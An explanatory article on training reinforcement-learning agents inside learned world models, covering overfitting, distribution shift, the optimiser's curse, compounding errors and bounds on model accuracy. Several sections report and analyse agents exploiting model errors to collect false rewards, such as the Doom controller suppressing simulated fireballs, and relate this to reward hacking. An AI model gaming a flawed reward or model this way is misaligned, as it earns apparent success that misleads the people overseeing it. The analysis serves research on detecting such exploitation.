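# Training an agent in a learned environment: false rewards from an overfit model, and co-training as a remedy

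## What is it to train an agent in a learned environment?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent usually practises in the real environment or in a simulator that engineers wrote by hand. A learned environment is instead a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what would follow each action. It is also called an environment model, a world model or a learned simulator. The agent practises on the network's predictions, and the designers hope that what works there will also work in reality.

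### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. At each step, the state of the arm and table includes the joint angles, the speeds, and the position of the cup. The agent picks an action, such as a small turn of each motor. The world then moves to a next state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward could be 1 when the gripper holds the cup and 0 at every other step. An episode is one attempt, from the resting position until the gripper has the cup or the arm hits the table.

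The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it as a mapping from states to actions, which may be a fixed choice for each state or a set of probabilities. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, with later ones counting for less:

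r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, a cup grasped at step 20 is worth 0.36 and a cup grasped at step 40 is worth 0.13, so the faster reach earns a higher return even though the reward itself does not depend on speed. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the return still to come from a given state.

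### Fitting the model and practising in it

Building the environment model is ordinary supervised learning. The arm first moves under some starting policy, possibly a poor one, and the engineers log every transition (state, action, reward, next state). They then adjust the network until its predictions are close to the logged data. The textbook version that Gammelli and colleagues give minimises the squared distance ‖f(s, a) − s′‖², summed over all logged transitions, where f(s, a) is the predicted next state and s′ is the actual one. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) have the network output a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward, so that it can represent noise as well as a best guess. When the state is a camera image, many systems first compress it into a short vector, called the latent state, and predict the next vector instead of the next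 image.

The policy then trains inside the model. It chooses an action in some starting state, the model predicts the next state and the reward, and the process repeats from the predicted state. This sequence is called a rollout. The sum of its discounted rewards is the predicted return, and the learning rule makes actions that led to high returns more probable.

A little algebra explains why a model can stand in for the world here. The probability of a whole rollout is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not contain the policy's parameters θ, and they drop out when one asks how the expected return V changes with θ. What remains is

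∇V(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · R ]

where π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step t, and R is the return of the rollout. The formula is the same whether the rollouts come from a real arm or from a network. That is very convenient. It also means that the rule pushes the policy towards a high predicted return exactly as hard as towards a real one, which is how agents come to exploit a model's errors.

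If the model is differentiable, one can update the policy's parameters by backpropagating the reward through the predicted steps instead of using the sampling formula. *World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that this method is highly sensitive to the model's accuracy. Another variant, called planning, trains no policy and instead uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions at each moment.

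### Why not practise on the real thing?

The main reason to train a robot in a learned environment is that training on the physical robot takes too long and breaks things. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, describes reinforcement learning on physical robots as often slow, expensive, difficult to reset and potentially unsafe. In the cup example, somebody has to put the cup back after every attempt, and an untrained policy will swing the arm into the table many times. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) also lists hardware wear, and notes that a hand-written simulator is not always a good substitute because physics engines model deformable objects, fluids and granular media poorly. A learned model can approximate how these behave by training on recordings.

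Another reason to learn a model is that it can be reused. An agent that learns without a model gets a policy for one reward, whereas the model of the arm and the table would still be useful for a second task, such as pushing the cup aside.

*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies inside a video model learned from real-robot recordings, then tests them on a physical robot. The video model needs only one starting image to produce a rollout. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from a fixed set of recordings, without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Although practicing in Minecraft itself is inexpensive and harmless, Hafner and colleagues chose this restriction because it matches robotics,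 where running a partly trained agent is often unsafe.

### Next state, reward, end of episode

The model usually makes three predictions, and each can be wrong while the others are right.

The model predicts the next state, the reward, and whether the episode has ended, and any of these predictions can be wrong. It may predict that the cup ends up in the gripper when a real cup would have tipped over. It may correctly predict that the gripper ends up holding the cup upside down, but still score this as a success. If hitting the table ends a real attempt but not a predicted one, the rollout continues after the crash and keeps collecting reward.

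*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) uses two separate small networks that read the latent state. One outputs the reward, and the other outputs the probability that the episode is over, which directly affects the return. Hafner and colleagues multiply all future reward by a factor that is 1 while the episode continues and 0 once it has ended. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step until it falls, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If the model misses the fall, it can add up to 99 points of discounted future reward that the robot would not receive in the real environment.

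*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) studies such a robot. An episode ends when any part of the robot's body other than a foot touches the floor. During planning, the method has only a prediction of whether the episode will end, and this prediction can be noisy enough to make the value estimates vary widely. To address this, the method scales down later rewards as the predicted probability of an ending accumulates, instead of cutting the rollout off based on a yes-or-no prediction.

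Some projects don't have to learn all of this. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020) assume that the reward function is known and learn only how states change. They call the assumption benign for many applications in control and robotics, and add that the reward is typically easier to learn than the dynamics. That seems right when the reward is based on something like the distance between a gripper and a cup.

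The reward is much harder to specify when it depends on somebody's opinion. When a language model answers a question, the next state is just the text so far plus the words the model adds, but the quality of the answer can't be calculated directly from the text. The usual approach is to collect human judgements of many answers and train a network, called a reward model, to predict them. Only the reward is learned in this case, and the agent still acts in a real environment or a trivially simple one.

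### Overfitting and distribution shift

A model can be wrong for two quite different reasons, and they call for different tests.

Suppose the log holds 100 reaches, all with the cup on the left half of the table. The engineers fit the model to 80 of them and set 20 aside. The average error on those 20 is the held-out error (also called validation loss). Here are two possible models, with invented numbers for the error in the predicted position of the cup:

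| | 80 reaches used for fitting | 20 reaches set aside | new policy, cup on the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1 mm | 12 mm | 40 mm |
| Model B | 4 mm | 5 mm | 35 mm |

Model A is overfit. Perhaps somebody bumped the table during a few of the 80 reaches, and the network, being large enough to memorise them, tied the sliding cup to the exact joint angles at those moments. The bump was an accident of the data. On fresh reaches of the same kind the pattern fails, and the held-out error exposes it. (The engineers do have to set aside whole reaches. Neighbouring steps of one reach are nearly identical, so a held-out step whose neighbours were used for fitting is hardly a test.)

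Model B passes that test but still fails because of distribution shift. The policy has changed, so the arm now visits states that the log does not contain. The 20 reserved reaches don't reveal the problem because they also come from the old policy. Rajeswaran and colleagues account for this by defining model error as an average over a particular distribution of states and actions, so a model's accuracy can only be stated for a given distribution.

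More data of the old kind fixes model A, and an experiment by Janner and colleagues suggests that it also helps model B somewhat. They fitted a model to data from one policy, kept improving the policy without refitting the model, and measured the model's error on each intermediate policy. The error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it grew more slowly for models trained on more data. A larger log therefore helps a model stay accurate when the policy changes a little. I would not assume that it helps with a cup at the far end of the table.

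For a current example with real numbers there is *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), which covers agents in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment where the agent types commands to carry out school science tasks. In one run the world model stayed fixed while the policy learned. The share of steps whose outcome it predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%. The network itself never changed, so the fall has to come from the situations that the policy was getting into. Models that kept learning during training, from the same starting point, stayed at 84–86%. (Each figure refers to the states that the run's own policy visited, so the runs did not sit quite the same exam.)

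The same measurements show that a model can predict some things much better than others. Between iterations 13 and 36, the continually updated models had 99% recall and 99% precision in predicting which commands the simulator would reject, but they predicted only 73–75% of the steps that ended an episode. The fixed model predicted about half of those steps.

### Dyna, and three ways to arrange the training

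Refitting the model while the agent learns is older than deep learning. Richard Sutton published a design called Dyna that does this in 1990 and 1991. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes it as a loop of real and hypothetical steps. The policy picks an action, and either the world or the model returns the next state and the reward r. After a real step, the program corrects the model. After either kind of step, it moves its value estimate for the old state towards r + γ × (value of the next state) and adjusts the policy to match.

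Sutton tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal, using 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for each real one. With 100, the agent generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, it learned only one more step of the path on each early trip, working back from the goal.

Sutton's models were tables of a small maze that the agent could explore completely, so overfitting in the modern sense was hardly an issue. The models became wrong because he changed the maze. In one experiment, with 10 hypothetical steps per real one, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 time steps. Only the version with a bonus for trying actions it had not taken in a long time found the shortcut. The others kept taking the long route, where they saw nothing that would correct the outdated part of their models. Sutton acknowledged this weakness from the start, describing planning with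 "ofttimes incorrect world models" in the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*.

Present-day methods differ mainly in when the model and the policy change. In fixed-model training, engineers fit the model once and then train the policy against it without further real data, as Hafner and colleagues did for Minecraft. In an alternating schedule, they update one first, then update the other against the new version. In a simultaneous schedule, they update both at once, each against the other's previous version.

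Alternating and simultaneous schedules are both forms of co-training, and the boundary between them is not always sharp in practice. An earlier Dreamer agent, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trains its world model, value network and policy concurrently while acting in the environment. Dyna is closest to an alternating schedule with very short turns. It takes one real step, corrects the model once, then takes ten or a hundred practice steps in the corrected model.

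## How does an overfit model come to give false rewards?

Under any of these schedules, the policy learns from whatever the model predicts. When a prediction is too favourable, the policy receives a false reward, one that the same behaviour would not earn in reality. This can happen even with a fairly good model, because training steers the policy towards the mistakes that raise the predicted return.

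### From a finite log to a false reward

In the robot arm example, the engineers have only 80 reaches to fit the model to, so its predictions for other reaches are guesses. Some are too high and others too low. The model might give a fast sideways grab a 70% chance of success when the true figure is 40%, and a slow grab from above 60% when the true figure is 80%. Averaged over the two actions, the errors nearly cancel, but the policy learns the sideways grab because the model rates it higher, even though it works only 40% of the time.

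The model's error about the slow grab also does harm. Because the model underestimates the action's reward, the policy stops choosing it and misses an opportunity, much as most of Sutton's maze agents never found the shortcut. Only overestimates appear as false rewards, because the policy keeps repeating the actions that the model overrates.

The same thing in symbols: write V(θ) for the real return of a policy with parameters θ, and e(θ) for the amount by which the model overstates it. The predicted return is V(θ) + e(θ), and training follows its slope,

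∇V(θ) + ∇e(θ)

with no way of telling the two terms apart. A clumsy policy has plenty of real improvements to make, so early in training the first term usually dominates. Near the best real policy it shrinks towards zero, and the second term has no reason to shrink with it. From then on, most of the push comes from model error. The two returns climb together at first, and then the predicted return goes on climbing while the real one levels off or falls.

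Distribution shift then makes the errors larger. Sideways grabs take the arm to positions that the 80 reaches hardly covered, where the model can overestimate the reward by more. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own work with physical robots, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) define model exploitation as the optimisation finding parts of the state space where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

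### Wrong state, wrong reward, missed ending

An error in any of the model's predictions can produce a false reward, even when the reward function is correct. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze. The learned model lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps, where a legal route takes 7. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the path through the wall is worth 0.86 and the legal route 0.70, so training favours the path through the wall. The reward function is correct because it gives a reward for reaching the goal, and the predicted state is at the goal. In the real maze, the agent walks into the wall and gets no reward.

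(Bhamidipaty and colleagues also count as exploitation a robotaxi that had no model of a pedestrian trapped under its chassis and drove on. That seems a stretch. The car acted on a wrong model, but exploitation as this field normally uses the word also needs an optimiser that favoured the error because it paid.)

The opposite case is a correct next state with a wrong reward. Suppose the gripper ended up closed in every recorded successful reach and stayed open in most failures. A reward network can then achieve low error by giving a high reward whenever the gripper is closed, even if it holds no cup. When the model correctly predicts that the gripper will close on empty air, the reward network still gives a reward close to 1. Ibarz and colleagues report that when robots plan with a learned video model, the planner can exploit inaccuracies in both the model and the reward function, which makes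 performance inconsistent. A later section covers the distinct form this problem takes when the reward network has learned from human judgements.

The last way a model can give false rewards is by failing to end an episode when it should. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which shares its title with the survey mentioned earlier, uses a model of a shooting game that predicts the probability that the player dies in the next frame. The simulated episode ends only if that probability is above 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber chose this cutoff because death is rare at any one step and they found random draws less stable. Under this rule, a policy that stays in states with a 40% chance of death per step never dies in the simulation, but in the real game it would survive ten such steps only about 6 times in 1,000. The false reward comes from the rule that turns the probability into a yes or a no,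 since the 40% prediction may be exactly right.

### The optimiser's curse

How much false reward can selection produce on its own? Suppose the policy can choose among n actions that are all really worth exactly 1.0. The model's predictions are right on average, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.2. For an action picked in advance, the expected prediction is 1.0. But the policy picks the action with the highest prediction, and the highest of many noisy numbers is usually one with a large upward error. The expected prediction for the winner is

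1.0 + 0.2 × κₙ

where κₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best-looking of 10 actions therefore has a predicted value of about 1.31, the best of 100 about 1.50, and the best of 1,000 about 1.65. All of them are still worth 1.0.

The winner's prediction grows slowly with the number of actions. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives κₙ as about 6.45 for ten billion draws, so even with that many actions the winner's prediction would only reach 2.29. This assumes the errors are normally distributed; if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the prediction grows faster.

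Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They described it in decision analysis, where a manager estimates the value of several projects, picks the one with the highest estimate and is on average disappointed. Economists call a closely related effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to policies learned from data, and warns that the predicted value can be far above the true one even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

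The curse does not need normal errors or independent ones. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes two lines. Let a be the action with the highest prediction and b the action that is really best. Then

predicted(a) − real(a) ≥ predicted(a) − real(b) ≥ predicted(b) − real(b)

The first step holds because b is really at least as good as a, and the second because a has the highest prediction. The noise doesn't affect which action is b, the best one, so if predictions are right on average, the last difference averages zero. The first difference, which is the overestimate for the winning action a, therefore averages zero or more.

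Correlation between prediction errors changes how much the chosen action's reward is overstated. Smith and Winkler use an example with two equally good actions, where each prediction is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 0.2. If the errors are independent, at least one prediction is too high 75% of the time, and the prediction for the chosen action is 0.1 too high on average. If the errors always agree, the two predictions are equal, so the average overstatement is zero. If they always disagree, one action is always overrated by 0.2, and the policy always picks it.

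With more actions, suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation. Part of each error is then common to all actions and cannot affect which one wins, and the overstatement shrinks by a factor of √(1 − correlation):

| Correlation between errors | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
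| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A neural network's errors are bound to be correlated, because its predictions for similar actions depend on the same weights and training examples. A thousand slightly different motor turns may amount to only a handful of independent tries. The independent figures are therefore roughly a worst case for positively correlated errors. The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks, because it is an average over many models that could have been fitted, and an engineer has only one, which can overrate all the actions together.

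Assuming that all actions have equal true values is also pessimistic. If one action is clearly better than the rest, the policy tends to pick it for good reason, and the overstatement shrinks. For three actions really worth 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, with the same error of 0.2, the figures in Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper imply that the prediction for the chosen action is about 0.11 too high, compared with 0.17 when all three are equal, and that the policy finds the best action 73% of the time. The original figures, which they replaced after a reader found an error in the simulation, would have put the overstatement at 0.04.

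So a noisy model can still be worth optimising against. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses this for language models that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. The share of the winner's apparent lead that is real equals the share of the variation in measurements that comes from true differences. Suppose the true values of the actions above also vary around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that half of the variation is real. The best-looking of 100 actions then has a predicted value of 1.71 and a real value of 1.35, which is less than predicted but still a decent improvement on 1.0.

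The real return can fall mainly because the model's errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose the arm has one well-practised grasp, really worth 1.2, which the model predicts with a standard deviation of 0.05. There are also 1,000 grasps that the log hardly covers, each really worth 0.6, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.2. The highest prediction among these is about 1.25, and roughly 70% of the time it exceeds the prediction for the good grasp. The agent then chooses a grasp that is really worth half as much. With only 10 such grasps, the highest prediction would be about 0.91, and the agent would nearly always choose the good grasp. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so the loss comes from the wider search.

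### Errors compound over a rollout

The calculation so far covers single actions, but a policy is trained on whole rollouts, in which the model's output becomes its next input. If the predicted gripper position is 1 mm off after the first step, the second step starts from the wrong place and adds its own error.

Let ε be the largest error that one step adds, and let L be the factor by which one step can stretch an error that is already there. The error after k steps is then at most

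ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With ε = 1 mm and 20 steps, this comes to about 9 mm if L = 0.9, 20 mm if L = 1, 57 mm if L = 1.1 and 187 mm if L = 1.2. A motion that settles down, such as a damped joint coming to rest, has L below 1, so small errors shrink. Contact amplifies them. Ibarz and colleagues note that the predicted and real trajectories can separate quickly after contact, even if the model is accurate for a single step. For example, if the gripper's predicted position is 5 mm off, the model can predict that it closes around the cup when the real gripper knocks the cup over.

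A similar calculation applies to text or board positions, where each prediction is either right or wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 20-step rollout has an 82% chance of having no errors, and a 100-step rollout has a 37% chance. With 95% accuracy per step, the chance for a 20-step rollout falls to 36%.

In addition, ε itself tends to grow during a rollout. The engineers fitted the model to real states, but after a step or two its input is a predicted state, slightly blurred or physically impossible, of a kind that never occurred in the log. This distribution shift happens even if the policy doesn't change.

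Compounding errors can lower a rollout's predicted return as easily as raise it. They lead to exploitation when the policy selects the rollouts with high predicted returns. Longer rollouts make this worse because the errors grow larger and there are more action sequences to select from. With 4 possible actions per step, there are over a million different sequences of 10 steps.

This fits a result from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They found that when an agent plans with a model estimated from data, a planning horizon shorter than the task's true one can give a better policy. Lowering the discount factor is enough to shorten the horizon. Their explanation comes from learning theory and resembles the reason for fitting a simple curve to a small data set. With a shorter horizon, fewer policies could come out best, so there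 are fewer ways to pick one that looks good only because of an accident in the data. The drawback is that the agent neglects more distant rewards.

### Overfit, uncovered or too simple

People often use "overfit" loosely for any model that an agent can exploit. The errors that the agent exploits can have different causes, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

**Overfitting proper** happens when the log covers a situation but has too few examples of it. It can happen even without a neural network, in a model that is just a table of success rates. Suppose there are 20 kinds of grasp, each of which really succeeds half the time, and engineers fill in the table by trying each one 3 times. A given grasp has a 1 in 8 chance of a perfect record, so there is a 93% chance that the table lists at least one of the 20 at 100%. The policy will then choose a grasp listed at 100%. With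 300 trials of each, the best-looking grasp would be listed at about 55%. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows more generally that a decision chosen because it does best on a sample looks better on that sample than it really is, and relates this to overfitting in machine learning.

More data of the same kind reduces overfitting. Regularisation also helps, for instance by penalising large weights, which pushes the network towards smoother functions. Early stopping helps too, by ending training once the held-out error stops falling. Both methods make it harder for the network to memorise chance patterns in the training data.

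Model B failed with the cup on the right half of the table because its training data didn't cover that half. Regularisation and early stopping can make the network's predictions there less extreme, but they can't replace the missing data, and more reaches on the left add little. Ibarz and colleagues say that optimising against a model succeeded in their work when the data covered a particularly broad range of states and actions.

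A model with this problem can still score well on held-out data, even if the log includes some data from the region where the model fails. Suppose the model's error is 4 mm on 99% of the logged data and 100 mm on the remaining 1%. The average held-out error is about 5 mm, which looks fine. If a new policy spends half its time in the bad region, the model's average error under that policy is 52 mm.

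**A model too simple for the task** mispredicts events that are clearly recorded in the log. If the network can only represent smooth motion, it will blur the moment when the cup tips, however many tipping cups are in the log. Ha and Schmidhuber had a version of this problem. They used a network with no information about the task to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers. It reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of the shooting game but did not reliably get the number of monsters right. They also worried that their prediction network was too small to hold everything in a larger data set. More data does not fix this problem, and stronger regularisation makes it worse. The engineers need a larger network, or one trained to keep what matters for the reward.

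| | Error on the fitted data | Held-out error on old data | More data of the same kind | Regularisation or early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting proper | low | high | cures it | helps |
| Missing coverage | low | low | helps little | helps little |
| Model too simple | high | high | no help | usually harmful |

A real model will have some of each kind of error, in different places. The policy responds only to the size and direction of the error, so an agent exploiting a model is not evidence that the model is overfit in the strict sense.

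### The fireballs that never formed

The best-known example of model exploitation, from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper, shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Their networks are tiny by today's standards, but few later papers compare predicted and real scores as clearly.

The game is a scenario called Take Cover in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stay put. The return is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average return over 100 consecutive episodes is above 750.

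Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and the probability of death. The second network outputs a mixture of five bell curves rather than a single best guess, so it can represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster that either shoots or doesn't. The policy, which they call the controller, was a single linear formula with 1,088 weights. An evolutionary algorithm improved it by running 64 variants at a time through 16 simulated episodes each and building on the better ones. The controller was trained entirely inside the model and played the real game only when Ha and Schmidhuber tested it.

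In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, a trick that doesn't exist in the real game. In some simulated episodes, the monsters never produced a fireball. When one began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it.

Ha and Schmidhuber offer two explanations. The controller had reached states far from the training data, where the model was wrong. It also had access to the model's internal memory, which they compare to seeing the whole state of a game engine instead of only the screen. Of its 1,088 inputs, 1,024 came from the prediction network's memory, so the controller could learn to steer the model's internal state directly, which no player of the real game can do.

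Their remedy was to make the model more random. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the model draws from its predicted possibilities. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the likeliest one, and at a high temperature it often takes others, so that fireballs swerve and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. A trick that depends on an exact sequence of moves is hard to carry out in such a world. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it over 100 real episodes. The figures after ± are the spread between episodes:

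| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller gets a nearly perfect score in the model but survives for only 193 steps in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber call that worse than random play, but given the spread of the scores, it is safer to call it no better than random. At 1.15, the model is harder than the real game, and the controller does better in the real game than in the model. It survives for 1,092 real steps, compared with 820 for the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time. At 1.30, the model is so difficult that the controller learns less, though its results in the real game vary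 much less between episodes.

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the result in the top row to what they call mode collapse, rather than to overfitting. A fireball is the less likely possibility at any given moment, and at a temperature of 0.10 the model practically never samples it, so the monsters do not shoot whatever the player does. The controller is still exploiting a wrong model, since it collects a return it would not get in the real environment. But finding the error took hardly any search, because almost any policy would have scored about 2,100, and a controller cannot learn from scores that do not depend on its actions. More recordings would not have helped, because the fault was in how the model sampled from its predictions. The trick of putting out fireballs is the better example of a policy finding and exploiting an error, but Ha and Schmidhuber give no separate scores for it.

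The predicted scores were no use for choosing the temperature. They fall steadily down the table, so an engineer who relied on them would have picked 0.10, which has the lowest real score of the five.

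## How accurate must the model be, and how is exploitation detected?

Ha and Schmidhuber found out how wrong their model was by running the agent in the real game. Theoretical bounds can partly show how far to trust a model before such a test. They use the model's error at a single step to limit how large the error in the return can be.

### The simulation lemma

This limit is the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh on exploration. The lemma measures the model's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its real probability. Suppose that after a certain motor turn the real arm keeps hold of the cup 97% of the time and drops it 3%, while the model predicts 99% and 1%. The distance is 0.02. Let δ be the largest such distance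 over all states and actions.

If the reward function is correct and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then for every policy

|predicted return − real return| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The error in the return grows at most with δ times the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The horizon counts once because it is roughly the number of steps at which a prediction can go wrong, and again because each wrong prediction can affect all the later reward. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that the arm keeps hold of the cup, the simulated arm goes on collecting reward for it. Errors in the reward function add only one factor of the horizon, because they don't put the arm in a wrong state. If the predicted reward is off by up to 0.1 at each step, the return is off by up to 0.1/(1 − γ).

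The largest possible return is also 1/(1 − γ), so the limit soon becomes useless. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, it allows an error of almost 10,000 in a return that cannot exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr explain why. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. After 200 steps that adds up to 200%, whereas the two distributions can really differ by at most 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Counting this properly, and writing h for the effective horizon, they get

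h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

This bound is the best possible, because a simple pair of worlds reaches it exactly. In one, the arm holds the cup forever and earns a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it drops the cup with probability δ at each step and earns nothing afterwards.

| Effective horizon | δ = 0.01, original | δ = 0.01, tight | δ = 0.001, original | δ = 0.001, tight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
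| 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 999 | 500 |

These limits apply to a single policy. The policy that scores best in the model can fall short of the best policy in the real environment by up to twice the limit, because the model may overrate the first and underrate the second. With δ = 0.001 and a horizon of 100, the shortfall can be as large as 18 points out of a possible 100.

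### Two policies in the wrong order

An engineer can live with a wrong predicted return if the model still picks the right policy. A model that overstates every policy by 20 points does no harm. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitability by order. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

V_real(π) > V_real(π′) and V_model(π′) > V_model(π)

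where V_real and V_model are the real and the predicted return.

The main theorem is that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable in this sense. It makes two exceptions. A trivial model gives all policies the same return, and an equivalent model puts every pair of policies in the same order as reality does. Any other model is exploitable as soon as the set of allowed policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every slight change to its action probabilities. (Reality must not be trivial either.)

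The proof compares the directions in which the real and predicted returns rise fastest at any given policy. If the two directions differ at all, some small change to the policy raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. Making a small change in that direction and another in the opposite direction gives two policies that the two returns rank in opposite orders. The harder part is to show that if the directions agree throughout the open subset, the two orders agree everywhere. This holds because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere else.

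This result is less dramatic than the paper's title. By definition, a model that is not equivalent to reality either reverses the order of some pair of policies or disagrees with reality about which policies are tied. The theorem adds that at least one pair must be reversed. It doesn't give the size of the reversal, which might involve two policies really worth 10.00 and 10.01, or show that training will ever find the pair. Even according to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and it may not apply to a small network. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, with its 1,088 weights, could not adjust its actions independently in many thousands of states, so its possible policies don't contain the open subset that the theorem requires.

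Restricting the agent to good policies does not avoid the problem, however, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, no matter how small the margin. It also holds for the set of all policies that are almost deterministic.

The definition copies one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent does well on a substitute reward and badly on the intended one. They compared two reward functions in one environment and proved the corresponding theorem, whereas the 2026 paper compares two environments with one reward function. Their proof doesn't carry over because doubling every reward doubles the return, but the return doesn't depend so simply on the transition probabilities. The 2026 paper's proof covers both differing reward functions and differing environments.

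The two problems differ when there is only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under a minor condition that the newer paper adds, there is always a substitute reward that orders the list differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. There is no such guarantee for environment models. In the counterexample, one policy earns reward at every step, another never does, and a third is in between, so every possible model orders them correctly, which is desirable in practice.

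### The safe horizon

A more useful question is when large reversals are impossible. Choose a tolerance ε and count a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that no such reversal exists, on any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

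Suppose the model and the real environment rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a gap of more than ε. The model's errors on the two policies then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error is larger than ε. Lobel and Parr's limit rules out an error that large for short enough horizons, and H is the horizon at which their limit equals ε.

With ε = 1, which is one step's full reward, the formula gives

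| δ | Safe horizon | Discount factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 |

A horizon below √(ε/δ) is always safe, and that is easier to remember. By this rule, planning ten times as far ahead takes a model a hundred times as accurate. At a discount factor of 0.99, the model may be wrong by no more than about 1 in 10,000 at any step. (A tolerance of 1 is strict when returns can reach 100. With a tolerance of 10, about 1 in 900 is enough.)

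Past the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain. It depends less on the size of the model's error than on whether the error favours the wrong policy. In the paper's three-state examples with a horizon of 10, a model with δ = 0.64 had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a guaranteed limit of 8.52, while a less accurate model, with δ = 0.81, had a largest reversal of only 0.66. A third model, with δ = 0.14, had no reversal because it mixed every true transition with some uniform randomness, which lowered the returns of good policies but left them the highest.

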